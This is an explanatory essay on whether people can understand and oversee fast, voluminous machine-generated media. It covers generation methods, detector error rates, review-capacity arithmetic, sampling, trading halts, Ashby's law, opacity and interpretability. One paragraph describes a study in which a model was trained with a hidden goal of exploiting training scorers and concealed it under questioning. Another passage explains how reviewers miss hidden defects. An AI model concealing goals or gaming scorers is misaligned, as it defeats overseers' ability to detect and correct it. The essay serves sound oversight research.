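# Whether humans can understand and oversee fast, complex machine-generated media

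## What machine-generated media are, and what it means to understand and oversee them

Machine-generated media are texts, images, sounds and videos that a generative model has produced wholly or largely. Developers train a generative model on a very large number of examples, such as web pages or captioned photographs, until it can produce new material that resembles them. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini generate text, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney make images, and Udio makes music. Such models now produce material much faster than anyone can read, watch or hear it, by processes that their developers only partly understand. Whether people can still understand and oversee these media depends a good deal on what "understand" and "oversee" mean.

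### How a model produces text and pictures

Most machine-generated text comes from large language models, which produce it one token (a common word fragment or a symbol) at a time. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) explains this process for policymakers. The model converts all the text so far into lists of numbers and uses them to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the response is complete.

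Suppose the text so far is "The council voted on Tuesday to". The model might give "approve" a probability of 0.5 and "reject" 0.2, with the rest spread thinly over thousands of other tokens. If the draw happens to land on "reject", the following sentences will probably describe a rejection. In symbols, the probability of a whole text of *n* tokens is a product of such steps:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

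Each factor depends on the text so far and on what the model learned in training. No factor depends on what the council did unless someone has put the minutes of the meeting into the prompt. Fourie and colleagues therefore advise treating the output as a plausible continuation that nobody has yet verified. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can also produce a different article the next time.

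Images are usually generated differently. Diffusion is the dominant method for making pictures from text, according to *Latent Reasoning in Continuous Space for Unified Multimodal Models* (2026), although some systems predict pieces of an image in sequence, much as a language model predicts tokens. Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026), in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, describe diffusion as a pair of opposite processes. During training, software adds random noise to a real picture, a little at each step, until only noise remains. A neural network learns to reverse those steps. To make a new picture, the software starts with fresh noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing some of the noise each time.

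*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) explains that diffusion models produce coarse structure first and fine detail later. The user's request enters as an extra term that steers the process. Many systems run this process on a compressed version of the picture. *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) notes that video models build on the same methods but must also keep motion consistent from frame to frame, which takes far more computing power.

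Training a model is expensive, but developers do it once, and each item after that requires only running the model. Running has also become faster. An ordinary language model has to run *n* times in sequence to produce *n* tokens. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a text model that avoids this by using the image method. It starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises them all together, about a dozen times on average, before moving to the next block. It produces roughly 1,500 tokens per second on a single chip. Its quality is somewhat lower than that of the token-by-token model the company built it from, but anyone may download and run it.

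In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) collected 186,507 online newspaper articles averaging 787 tokens. At DiffusionGemma's speed, one chip would produce a text of that length in about half a second.

A person who types a prompt therefore chooses very little of what comes out. The U.S. Copyright Office demonstrated this in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2*, its January 2025 report on who, if anyone, is the author of such works. The office gave Google's Gemini a long prompt for a photograph of a bespectacled cat in a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper. The picture had the cat, the glasses and the pipe, but not the highly detailed wood the prompt asked for. Gemini supplied the cat's breed, size, pose and expression, which the prompt hadn't specified, and added a human hand holding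 the newspaper. When the office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different cat.

Some people who wrote to the office disputed the conclusion that prompts alone give too little control to make someone an author. They argued that a user who revises a prompt hundreds of times is like a painter who keeps reworking a canvas until the picture is right. The Authors Guild compared the same activity to spinning a roulette wheel until a good number comes up. The painter comparison is partly right, since a user who rejects ninety-nine pictures has exercised judgment. But the user is judging finished pictures, and the details of the hundredth are as unplanned as those of the first. For oversight, this lack of planning matters more than the copyright question, because a human author can usually be asked why a detail is there, while there may be nobody who had a reason for a detail in a generated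 picture.

### Content, origin and process

A reader can understand a news article in at least three ways. Understanding its content means knowing what it says and whether it is right. Understanding its origin means knowing who or what made it. If a model wrote the article, understanding the process means knowing why the model produced this text rather than another.

One of the articles that Russell and colleagues examined, from the *Calexico Chronicle* in California, concerns a grant for more shade and greenery on school campuses. A parent in the district can follow every sentence and call the school to check the facts, yet still be mistaken about where part of the text came from. An AI detector, a program that estimates whether a text is machine-generated, classed the article as human-written, but the researchers judged that one quotation in it came from a model. They guess that somebody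 supplied the quotation ready-made, in which case the reporter may not have known its origin either.

A reader who sees an honest label on a generated article learns its origin but only a little about its accuracy. Russell and colleagues checked 100 articles that the detector had classed as AI-generated and 100 that it had classed as human-written. They found at least one hallucinated claim (a fluent statement that is false or unsupported, such as an invented quotation) in 41 of the first group and 5 of the second. This difference is a good reason to check generated articles more carefully. But 59 of the articles classed as AI-generated had no such claim, and some classed as human-written did, so knowing an article's origin cannot replace checking its content.

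Readers have almost no access to the process, and developers have little more. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the billions of computations behind each word Claude writes as inscrutable to its developers. The company's researchers looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku for patterns of activity that correspond to concepts. When they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found a pattern for Texas that came before the answer "Austin". When they replaced it with the pattern for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The experiment explains how the model reached "Austin", but knowledge of the process is separate from knowledge of the content, and confirming that Austin is correct still takes a source such as an atlas.

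Asking the model for an explanation is an unreliable shortcut. When the researchers traced how Claude added 36 and 59, they found one path that estimated the sum and another that worked out the last digit. But when they asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, carrying the one. Tracing captured only a fraction of the computation. It took a few hours of human work even for prompts of a few dozen words, and nobody was doing it for a newspaper article.

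### Measuring mistakes about origin

Much of the evidence on origin comes from people or detectors that judge whether items are human-made or machine-generated. Their sensitivity is the share of machine-generated items they correctly identify, and their false positive rate is the share of human-made items they wrongly flag as machine-generated. Prevalence is the true share of machine-generated items in the collection being judged.

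Suppose a model wrote 10 of 100 articles and people wrote the other 90, and a detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% checks them all.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-generated | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Human-made | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

If 10 of 100 articles are machine-generated, a detector that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of human-made articles will flag 17 articles. More than half of those flags will be wrong, because the 10% false positive rate applies to 90 human-made articles. If 50 of the 100 were machine-generated, the same detector would flag 40 of them and 5 human-made ones, so nearly nine in ten flags would be right. The reliability of an accusation against a single writer therefore depends on both the false positive rate and the prevalence of machine-generated articles.

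For a whole collection one can often do better, because the errors can be subtracted. If *r* is the share of items flagged, *s* the sensitivity, *f* the false positive rate and *p* the prevalence, then r = p·s + (1 − p)·f, and so

p = (r − f) / (s − f)

In the example, (0.17 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) gives the true 10%. The formula needs accurate values for *s* and *f*, and most disputes about detectors begin with those values.

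Russell and colleagues, some of whom work for the company that makes the detector, checked *f* by running the detector on 5,029 opinion pieces that three national newspapers had published before December 2022, when hardly anyone could have used ChatGPT. It flagged 5, or about 0.1%. In their main sample, it flagged roughly 17,000 articles, about 9% of the total. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, fewer than 200 of those would be false alarms. This is reassuring, though polished opinion pieces from national papers may be easier to classify than local weather reports. The 9% also includes many articles in which the detector found both human and machine passages, and nobody can tell how much of the work the model did on those.

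### What oversight consists of

Oversight means observing what a system does, judging it, and being able to correct it in time. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it similarly, as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when its processes or outputs create risks. They add that intervening requires both the understanding to recognise that something needs doing and the control to do it. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) treats judgment as a separate step between monitoring and intervening, and calls it interpretation.

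An editor overseeing a newspaper's language model has to observe, judge and correct its drafts, and can do one of these without the others. Reading each draft is observation. Judging a draft may require calling the person it quotes, and an editor who only reads the drafts will approve a well-written invented quotation. Correction is fully effective only before publication, since many readers of a false story will never see the retraction. The editor also has to be fit for the job and care about it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists self-control, which a tired overseer lacks, and suitable motives alongside knowledge and the power to intervene. An arrangement that makes a person responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means looks like control from the outside. Gaube and colleagues warn about such arrangements and propose measuring oversight by how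 much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

People can oversee a single item, the system that makes the items, or the culture that the items together form. Gaube and colleagues give medical examples of the first two. A radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report on one patient is overseeing an item, and can help that patient now. A designer who watches the system's performance over many patients and eventually retrains it is overseeing the system, and can notice a slow decline that no single report would reveal.

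Their definition covers an AI system used for a specific task and watched by people whom an organisation has appointed and trained to do so. It does not cover machine-shaped culture, the shared stock of stories, styles, facts and habits so far as machines generate, rank or pass it on, because nobody is appointed to oversee it. Every article in a county's newspapers could be accurate, and every model could work as its developers intended, while the papers drifted towards the same few topics and turns of phrase without any editor or developer making an identifiable mistake. The newspaper audit by Russell and colleagues is a fair example of what people can do at this level. They observed a whole collection and judged part of it, but had no power to correct anything.

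This matters to alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people want, because people can correct a system only if they notice that its output departs from what they want. After the main training, developers adjust language models towards human preferences. If the people who express those preferences mistake plausible falsehoods for good answers, the adjustment makes plausible falsehoods more likely. A model can also depart from what people want in ways that its answers don't reveal. Anthropic trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting biases in the automated scorers that developers use in training. Direct questions mostly failed to reveal the goal, but researchers found traces of it when they examined the model's internal activity. Because Anthropic had planted the goal, the experiment doesn't show how well the same tools would find one that arose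 by accident.

### Speed, volume and opacity

Each part of oversight can fail for different reasons, and discussions of machine-generated media often fail to distinguish three of these reasons. Speed is an obstacle when an output takes effect before a person can judge it. A cloned voice on a telephone call is difficult to judge only because of speed. The listener has just one item to assess and might well recognize it as fake with an hour to think, but has to respond in seconds.

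Volume is an obstacle when the amount of material exceeds review capacity, which is how much the available reviewers can examine properly in a given time. An archive of a million generated articles poses this problem even if nobody adds to it. More reviewers would help. Checking a random sample would also help if the aim is to learn about the archive as a whole rather than to catch every bad article.

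Opacity, which comes in several kinds, is the condition in which people cannot tell why a system produced the output it did. The Copyright Office's cat picture is an example where neither speed nor volume is the problem. Anyone can see that the human hand holding the newspaper should not be there and reject the picture immediately. But another week of study or a hundred more reviewers would not explain how the hand got there, or whether the next picture will have one too.

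## The argument that output is too fast and too plentiful to supervise

The argument that machines can outrun their supervisors is much older than generative models. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), made it in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He wanted to correct a common belief that people can always interfere with a machine because they made it. One of the most impressive learning machines at the time was an IBM program that played checkers, and he reported that such a program could beat the person who had written it after 10 to 20 hours of play and training.

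### Wiener's argument

His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. People may be able to understand any machine they build, sooner or later.
2. Understanding takes time, possibly years, and nothing guarantees that it will take less time than the machine needs to do its work.
3. Machines do many tasks much faster than people, so someone may work out what a machine was doing only long after it has finished.
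4. Criticism that arrives so late cannot prevent anything. To prevent a disaster, people's understanding has to keep pace with the machine's performance.

A supervisor also needs information, not just the power to intervene. Wiener compares a badly informed supervisor to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because the body gives no signal of its position. In the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water and almost drowns because he cannot stop it. Wiener points out that if the boy had needed to look up the right spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before finding it.

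Wiener's other example is a bottle factory that runs automatically at maximum output. Its owner may go bankrupt from unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The factory is easy to understand and slow compared with a computer, but news about sales reaches the owner too late to prevent the bankruptcy.

Wiener concludes that a person and a machine work together poorly when they operate on very different time scales, whichever is slower. His example of a slow process is science, where a scientist contributes for a few decades and sees only a small part of a much longer process. Machine-shaped culture could pose both difficulties, since a model produces an article in seconds, while a drift in what newspapers cover may take years to notice.

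Arthur Samuel, who wrote IBM's checkers program, replied in *Science* a few months later. In the passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he insists that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have come from its programmer. This reasonably answers Wiener's warnings about machines dominating their makers, but it doesn't address the argument about time. The bottle factory's owner goes bankrupt even though the factory has no will and does exactly what he asked for.

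A bigger weakness is that the argument applies only if the machine acts before anyone has approved the action. Wiener limits his conclusion to actions too "fast and irrevocable" for anyone to interrupt. In those cases, he writes, people had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want. But a newspaper can hold every generated article until an editor has read it, and then the model's speed does no harm by itself. The problem becomes volume instead, because the editor has to read all the drafts, leave most of them unpublished or start publishing articles unread.

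### Coverage and delay

Two simple formulas describe the editor's position. Coverage is the share of items that reviewers have time to examine properly:

coverage = review capacity / (items per day × minutes per item)

The damage from a late correction depends on how many items went out in the meantime:

items released before a correction = rate of release × delay

Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports that uploads of AI-generated tracks to the company's streaming service peaked at 90,000 a day in June 2026. If each track lasts three minutes, listening to one day's uploads once would take 4,500 hours, or about 563 eight-hour shifts. A team of 50 people working one shift each could hear about 9% of them.

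With 220 working days in a year, full coverage would take roughly 930 full-time listeners. That would be expensive but possible, and whether it is worth the money depends on how much harm a bad track can do. Judging a track also takes more than hearing it once. A listener who suspects that it copies an existing song has to find that song and compare the two.

Suppose a fault affects the whole stream and the service takes two days to notice and correct it. In that time, 180,000 tracks get through. Hiring helps less with this delay than with coverage. Even with unlimited staff, a listener needs three minutes to hear a three-minute track at normal speed, while about 190 more tracks arrive. Somebody then has to decide what the fault is and who may switch off what, and a larger staff will not necessarily decide faster.

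Large language models can generate text faster than people can read it. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute, with most between 175 and 300. *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed* gives an output speed of 78.1 tokens per second for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, a large language model released in 2026. That is about 3,500 words per minute, using the rule of thumb that four tokens make three English words.

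Keeping up with this one stream of text would take about 15 average readers who never paused, or between 12 and 20 across Brysbaert's range of reading speeds. Running nonstop, the model would produce about 5 million words a day, which would take 44 people to read in eight-hour shifts. The faster DiffusionGemma, at 1,500 tokens per second, would need more than 280 readers at once. Providers normally run many such streams in parallel.

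Before generative models, text took longer to write than to read. Even a fast typist copying a text rarely manages more than 100 words a minute, and composing is slower, so one editor could read everything that several writers produced. Few institutions had to plan for text being produced faster than people could read it.

Faster reading cannot restore the old ratio. Brysbaert cites a review in which Rayner and colleagues concluded that people cannot read more than 1,000 words per minute without a severe loss of understanding. Even at that speed, one DeepSeek stream would occupy three or four people. Audiobooks run at 140 to 180 words per minute, and an older review that Brysbaert discusses found that comprehension of sped-up speech declines slowly until about 275 words per minute and more quickly beyond that. A reviewer could therefore perhaps cut listening time by two-fifths, but neither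 faster reading nor faster listening speeds up fact-checking.

### When volume keeps growing

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, applies the same arithmetic to institutions such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals. Naito had already argued in *The Supervision Paradox* (2026) that once output outruns human processing, oversight becomes nominal. People continue to approve items and to take the blame for them, but no longer examine them properly. *Flow-by-Flow* gives three conditions under which this becomes permanent:

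- A person or an organisation, not the AI system, is accountable for errors.
- Review capacity is bounded and grows slowly.
- Anyone may submit material, and submitters can expand their output cheaply.

Naito also limits the argument to fields where errors can do severe harm and no mechanical check can establish whether an item is correct. The argument does not cover AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed hospital staff, because the volume of output depends on the number of patients rather than the model's speed.

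This kind of overload can be hard for an organization to detect. Suppose an office receives 1,000 applications a month, 2% of them contain a serious error, and reviewers catch 80% of the errors. They catch 16 and miss 4. Then applications triple, and the same reviewers have so much less time for each one that the share of errors they catch falls by two-thirds. They now miss 44 of 60 errors, but the office's records still show 16 caught, the same as before.

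The catch rate in this example is invented, but there is evidence that people review worse when they have less time per item. Naito cites a study by Frakes and Wasserman (2017) of patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application after a promotion. The study found that promoted examiners searched less and granted more patents than before, and that the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

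The core of *Flow-by-Flow* is a claim about growth. Supervisory load is the number of items multiplied by the reviewer time each one needs. If load grows by a fixed percentage *g* each year while capacity grows by a fixed amount, load must overtake capacity eventually. Let *s* be initial capacity divided by initial load, and *a* the yearly addition to capacity as a share of its starting level. The crossing comes in the year *t* that solves

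(1 + g)ᵗ = s(1 + at)

Say an office starts with three times the capacity it needs, adds 10% of its original capacity every year, and faces load growth of 30% a year. Changing one number at a time gives these results:

| Change | Years until load exceeds capacity |
|---|---|
| None | 6.0 |
| Capacity doubled throughout | 9.3 |
| Growth in load halved to 15% | 14.2 |

In this example, doubling the staff delays overload by about three years, and halving the growth rate delays it by about eight. Naito therefore thinks that hiring, training and better tools can only postpone overload unless they make capacity grow at the same compound rate as load.

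The algebra is correct, so the dispute is about whether the conditions hold. The evidence that output can expand with little effort is fairly good. Naito cites a study of more than two million preprints (papers that researchers post before peer review), in which authors who adopted language models increased their output by 23.7% to 89.3%. But Naito acknowledges that this was a one-time increase, and the formula requires growth that continues year after year. If every author increased output by 89.3% once, reviewers who had been working at half capacity would rise to about 95% and never be overloaded. Continued compound growth requires something more, such as better models that let each author produce more every year. That is plausible, but the preprint study doesn't establish it.

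The claim that review capacity grows slowly is more plausible for trained people working alone than for reviewers with machine help. Naito replies that when a person is accountable, somebody must verify the machine checker too. That is true, but the work of verifying it need not grow in proportion to the number of items. An office could test its checker on a few thousand cases whose answers it already knows, and it need not triple the size of the test when submissions triple. The test might still miss the errors that matter, and people who work with a mostly reliable checker may stop looking hard at its output (automation bias).

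It is also not known whether each item is getting harder to review. Naito divides the work into deciding what kind of statement a passage makes, judging it by the right standard, and responding. A more accurate model can reduce only the judging. A reviewer still has to tell a factual report from a guess, and a rejected application still needs a reasoned letter. This makes sense, but Naito concedes that there is no direct evidence on how reviewer time per item changes. The answer matters for the conclusion because, if only the number of items grows, a limit on submissions is enough to keep load within capacity for the full 30 years of Naito's simulation.

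The condition about accountability narrows the argument most. A patent examiner has to review each application, but nobody has to hear a song before it appears on a streaming service. Most posts, pictures and tracks reach their audience without human approval, so there is no review that could become a formality. *Flow-by-Flow* accurately describes institutions that promise to examine everything, but little of it applies to a social media feed.

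Naito proposes limiting what enters review without judging its content. A score based on countable features, such as the number of claims and pages in a patent application, estimates how much work each submission will cause. The institution fixes the hours its reviewers spend, for example 100 a week, and admits oversized or excess submissions only if the submitter meets a requirement that cannot be met in bulk. To show that such a requirement is possible, Naito describes a waiting room where an applicant with verified identity sits for two hours or more per submission, but doesn't recommend adopting it. *Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026), on reviewing in machine learning, expects even plain caps on submissions to bring marginal relief at best.

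In Naito's simulation of 100,000 sets of assumed values, the median year of failure is the fifth with better supervision alone and the eighth with the full design. Most of the full design's advantage disappears if submitters learn to evade the score within about six years. Nobody has tried the design, so these results depend on the assumptions and are not a forecast. The more durable benefit is that reviewers always have enough time for the items they do review, while the backlog becomes visible and the institution has to decide openly who waits.

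### Checking a sample

So far the arithmetic has assumed that someone examines every item. A supervisor who wants to know about the collection as a whole can get away with far fewer. Suppose a share *q* of the items is defective and a reviewer examines *n* of them, chosen at random. The chance that all *n* are clean is (1 − q)ⁿ. To find the sample size at which this chance falls to 5%, set

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

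and take logarithms:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q) ≈ 3/q

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small *q*, ln(1 − q) is close to −q. For a defect rate of 1%, the exact answer is 299 items. If a reviewer examines 299 random items and finds no defect, either the rate is below 1% or the result had at most a one in twenty chance of occurring.

The result of this calculation hardly depends on the size of the collection. Checking 299 of a day's 90,000 tracks takes about 15 hours of listening, which two people could do in a day, while listening to all of them would take 563 shifts. Sampling is the best reply to the claim that volume alone makes supervision impossible. However, 1% of 90,000 is still 900 tracks, and the reviewers would find almost none of them.

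Checking for rare defects requires very large samples. To support a claim that fewer than one item in 100,000 is dangerous, a reviewer must examine about 300,000 items, more than three days of uploads, and find none that are dangerous. To have a 95% chance of catching the only dangerous item in a day's uploads, the reviewer must examine 95% of them. Sampling can therefore estimate how often a model misquotes people, but it is nearly useless for finding a single set of lethal instructions.

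Random sampling can also miss clustered defects. A model might answer questions well in general but get everything wrong about one medicine. If one question in 1,000 concerns that medicine, a random sample of 300 answers has a 74% chance of containing none about it. The reviewer would correctly report a low overall error rate, but every patient who asked about the medicine would still get a wrong answer. Sampling each topic separately would solve this if the reviewer knew in advance which topics to separate. Defects can also cluster in time. If the developer updates the model overnight, a clean sample from Monday is weak evidence about Tuesday's answers.

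The formula also assumes that reviewers recognise a defect when they see one. If they notice only a share *c* of defects, they need about 3/(q·c) clean items. With a defect rate of 1% and reviewers who notice one defect in ten, the required sample grows from 299 items to about 3,000. If a defect is hidden so well that reviewers never notice it, *c* is zero and no sample is large enough. Producers can also hide defects outside the sample if they can predict which items will be checked. A supplier who knows that reviewers check the first ten tracks on every account will make those ten good.

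### Limits set in advance

Sampling saves labour, but collecting and judging a sample still takes time. When harm occurs within seconds, a supervisor has to decide the response in advance. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory could have fitted a switch that stops production when the warehouse holds 10,000 unsold bottles. This would require counting the bottles but not understanding the market.

Financial markets have the most experience with this problem. On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report that explosions at the White House had injured President Barack Obama. Automated trading programs, some of which scan news for alarming words, reacted along with human traders. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell by about 1% within minutes. The Associated Press and the White House denied the story,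 and prices recovered within a few more minutes. People had corrected the error very quickly by ordinary standards, but still too late for anyone who had sold at the bottom.

American exchanges introduced automatic halts after the crash of October 1987. Under the rules in force since April 2013, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index stops trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it again, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. The tweet caused a far smaller fall, which did not trigger a market-wide halt. A 1% threshold would have caught it, but would also have interrupted trading on many ordinary days.

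A halt worked in an earlier incident. On 6 May 2010, during the collapse in share prices known as the flash crash, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in a major stock index future for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover, according to a joint report by the two American market regulators. Five seconds is far too short for anyone to understand a crash, and the regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation.

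Halts therefore avoid the timing problem in Wiener's argument. People choose the threshold beforehand, when they have time to think, and a machine applies it at machine speed. This works only if some measurable quantity tracks the harm, the system can stop safely, and a false alarm does little damage. Markets have publicly visible prices, and a 15-minute pause is usually tolerable.

Media rarely have anything as convenient. A platform can slow a flood of spam by counting uploads per account or shares per minute and pausing whatever exceeds a limit. But the false tweet was one short message from an account that millions of people trusted, and no limit on volume would have stopped it. A limit on how fast a message spreads would also delay a true report of an explosion when people most need it.

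A platform can also act automatically on what a detector flags. Deezer keeps tracks flagged as AI-generated out of its recommendations, and *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that it has excluded more than 42 million so far, which is more than any team of listeners could check. The system acts on the detector's mistakes just as quickly. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of human-made tracks, and people uploaded about as many tracks as machines did, about 90 human-made tracks would disappear from recommendations every day.

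Limits become more important when machines consume what other machines produce, as the trading programs did with the tweet. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) examine how AI agents (programs built on language models that plan and act in several steps) interact across organisations. One failure that concerns them is oversight becoming overloaded faster than humans can intervene. Somebody can usually stop all the agents involved if they belong to one company, but no single organisation can do so when they belong to several, so a limit works only if all of those companies have agreed to it.

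### Ashby's law of requisite variety

People who argue that humans cannot supervise complex systems sometimes cite a theorem from *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) by the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby. Ashby used "variety" to mean the number of distinguishable states something can be in. A regulator responds to disturbances to try to keep an outcome acceptable. If different disturbances always lead to different outcomes when the response is the same, a regulator with *R* possible responses facing *D* possible disturbances cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below *D*/*R*.

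Ashby summarized his argument by saying that only variety can destroy variety. For example, a machine might break down in 12 ways when its mechanic knows only 3 repairs. If each repair has a different result for each breakdown, the 12 breakdowns will lead to at least 4 different results, whichever repairs the mechanic chooses. At most one of those results can be the machine running exactly as it should, and the mechanic would need at least 12 repairs to guarantee it.

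Applied to media, the law does rule out some arrangements. An editor who can only publish or reject cannot turn drafts with different flaws into good articles. Someone has to be able to correct a figure in one and remove an invented quotation from another.

But this doesn't mean an overseer must be as complex as the system that produces the items, because only the variety that affects the outcome the overseer cares about matters. Most of the differences among a million generated songs are irrelevant, for example, if the overseer only wants to know whether the uploader is committing fraud. The theorem also assumes that different disturbances lead to different outcomes under the same response. An off switch violates this assumption, since switching off a model stops its output whatever it was about to produce. Stopping a system can therefore take very little variety in the overseer's responses,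 though getting good work out of it may take a lot.

Ashby's law also does not account for time, so it does not strengthen Wiener's worry about speed. A mechanic who can make all 12 repairs can still arrive too late to save the machine. The repairs are also no help if the mechanic cannot tell which breakdown has occurred.

An overseer with too few responses can add more, by hiring specialists or using better tools, or can reduce the variety that needs handling. A newspaper might let its model write only weather reports from a fixed table of measurements, so that an editor or a simple program can check every number against the table. Naito makes a similar comparison with a thermometer, whose reader knows in advance that the output will be a temperature. With such a restriction, the newspaper gives up most of what a general-purpose model can do.

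## The argument that learned models are too opaque, and studies of their insides

According to the argument from opacity, developers may be unable to say why a generative model produced a particular picture or paragraph, even with unlimited time, because they write the procedure by which it learns from examples but not what it learns. Wiener, by contrast, granted that people might eventually understand any machine they build.

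### Three kinds of opacity

Some obstacles to such an explanation are much easier to remove than others. The information scholar Jenna Burrell distinguishes three kinds of opacity in *How the machine thinks* (2016), which deals with systems that classify and rank things, such as spam filters and credit scoring:

- Companies and states keep some systems secret.
- Most people lack the technical skill to read code.
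- Machine learning does not match human reasoning. Training adjusts a huge number of quantities together until the system scores well (high-dimensional optimisation), and nothing requires any of those quantities to mean something to a person.

All three apply to the U.S. Copyright Office's picture of a cat, to which Gemini added a human hand nobody had requested. Google does not publish Gemini's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Users also cannot see whether the software reworded their prompt before making the picture, as some image generators do, though Google could easily tell them. Even if Google published everything, the office's lawyers could not read the files, but they could hire an engineer who can. The engineer would find no instruction to draw a hand, because the same weights produced the hand, the glasses, the pipe and the model's other pictures.

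Legally requiring developers to disclose information reduces secrecy, and education builds skill. Neither would help the engineer, so the claim that nobody can understand these models depends on the mismatch.

### Essential opacity

The philosopher Paul Humphreys, in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), defined a kind of opacity that nobody can remove. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant" elements, roughly those that matter for deciding whether to accept the result. It is essentially epistemically opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Secrecy and lack of skill create only the weaker kind of opacity, because people can learn what they do not yet know.

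Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, whose calculations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce. Generative models also fit this description. A language model with 10 billion weights performs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, or 20 billion operations. A person checking one operation per second nonstop would need more than 600 years to check a single token.

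But it is doubtful that every operation is relevant. Humphreys notes that one reader of a mathematical proof may treat a step as part of the justification while another finds it too trivial to count. An accountant can likewise explain why a spreadsheet's total rose without following the computer's arithmetic. If a few dozen larger steps are enough to explain a model's output, a person could know all of them and would not need to follow the 20 billion operations.

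The definition also doesn't distinguish between knowing most of the relevant elements and knowing none. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees. This view is more useful for oversight, since an engineer who understands a third of a process may be able to fix a fault that no one else understands. Other philosophers object that the definition puts too much weight on the person. Alvarado (2021) argues in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from the observer's limits. Beisbart (2021) finds the definition too narrow in *Opacity thought through* and proposes defining opacity as a method's disposition to resist knowledge and understanding.

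Learned models such as Gemini are also hard to understand because nobody decided what the numbers inside them stand for. Many simulations don't have this problem. The scientists who write a weather simulation, for example, choose its equations and know which number stands for air pressure.

### Whether machine abstractions translate into human terms

M. Beatrice Fazi, a media philosopher, thinks those numbers cannot be fully translated. Fazi's *Beyond Human* (2021) considers a program that learns to recognise a handwritten zero. A person might describe a zero as an upright oval. The program instead processes thousands of scans and finds complex patterns of lighter and darker pixels, which it handles as tables of numbers. Fazi argues that no human would or could have abstracted the same properties from the scans.

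Fazi calls human and machine abstraction incommensurable, a term from Greek mathematics for two lengths with no common unit of measurement. Fazi argues that two parties need some shared experience to communicate an abstraction, and that people share none with a computer. Any explanation of a generated picture would then translate it into human terms and leave out what actually mattered. Fazi still considers comparison possible, but difficult and always partial.

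The argument fits some systems better than others. Fazi's opening example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without any human games. Generative models learn from texts and pictures that people made for one another, so human categories should often be useful to them. A model that predicts the next word of a council report will do better if it distinguishes mayors from towns. In a later article, *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, Fazi holds that language models construct "a representational world within" rather than referring to the world outside. That could be true even if many parts of the inner world match human categories, and researchers can look for such matches inside the models.

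### Attribution graphs

Interpretability is research that tries to explain a model's outputs from its internal workings. One of its most detailed methods is the attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that led to one output. Researchers at Anthropic introduced these graphs in 2025 in two papers, *Circuit tracing* and *On the biology of a large language model*. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to models that take in both pictures and text. It works roughly like this:

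1. Researchers train a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate certain parts of the model. A single unit in the original often responds to many unrelated things. The transcoder has many more units, called features, of which only a few are active at once, so each is easier to interpret. Someone labels a feature by looking at the passages that activate it.
2. They run the model on one prompt and hold several parts of the calculation fixed at the values they took on that prompt. The influence of one feature on another then becomes a simple multiplication.
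3. They calculate the influence of each source *s* on each target *t* as A = a · w, where *a* is how active the source is and *w* is the strength of the connection. A feature with activity 3 and connection strength 0.5 contributes 1.5 to its target.
4. They delete the weak connections, and human experts work out a readable diagram from the rest.
5. They suppress or strengthen a feature in the original model and see whether the output changes as the diagram predicts.

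The Anthropic researchers used this method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. They gave it a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and Claude ended the second line with "rabbit". Claude produces one token at a time, but features for the possible rhymes "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a line ending in "green", which no longer rhymed.

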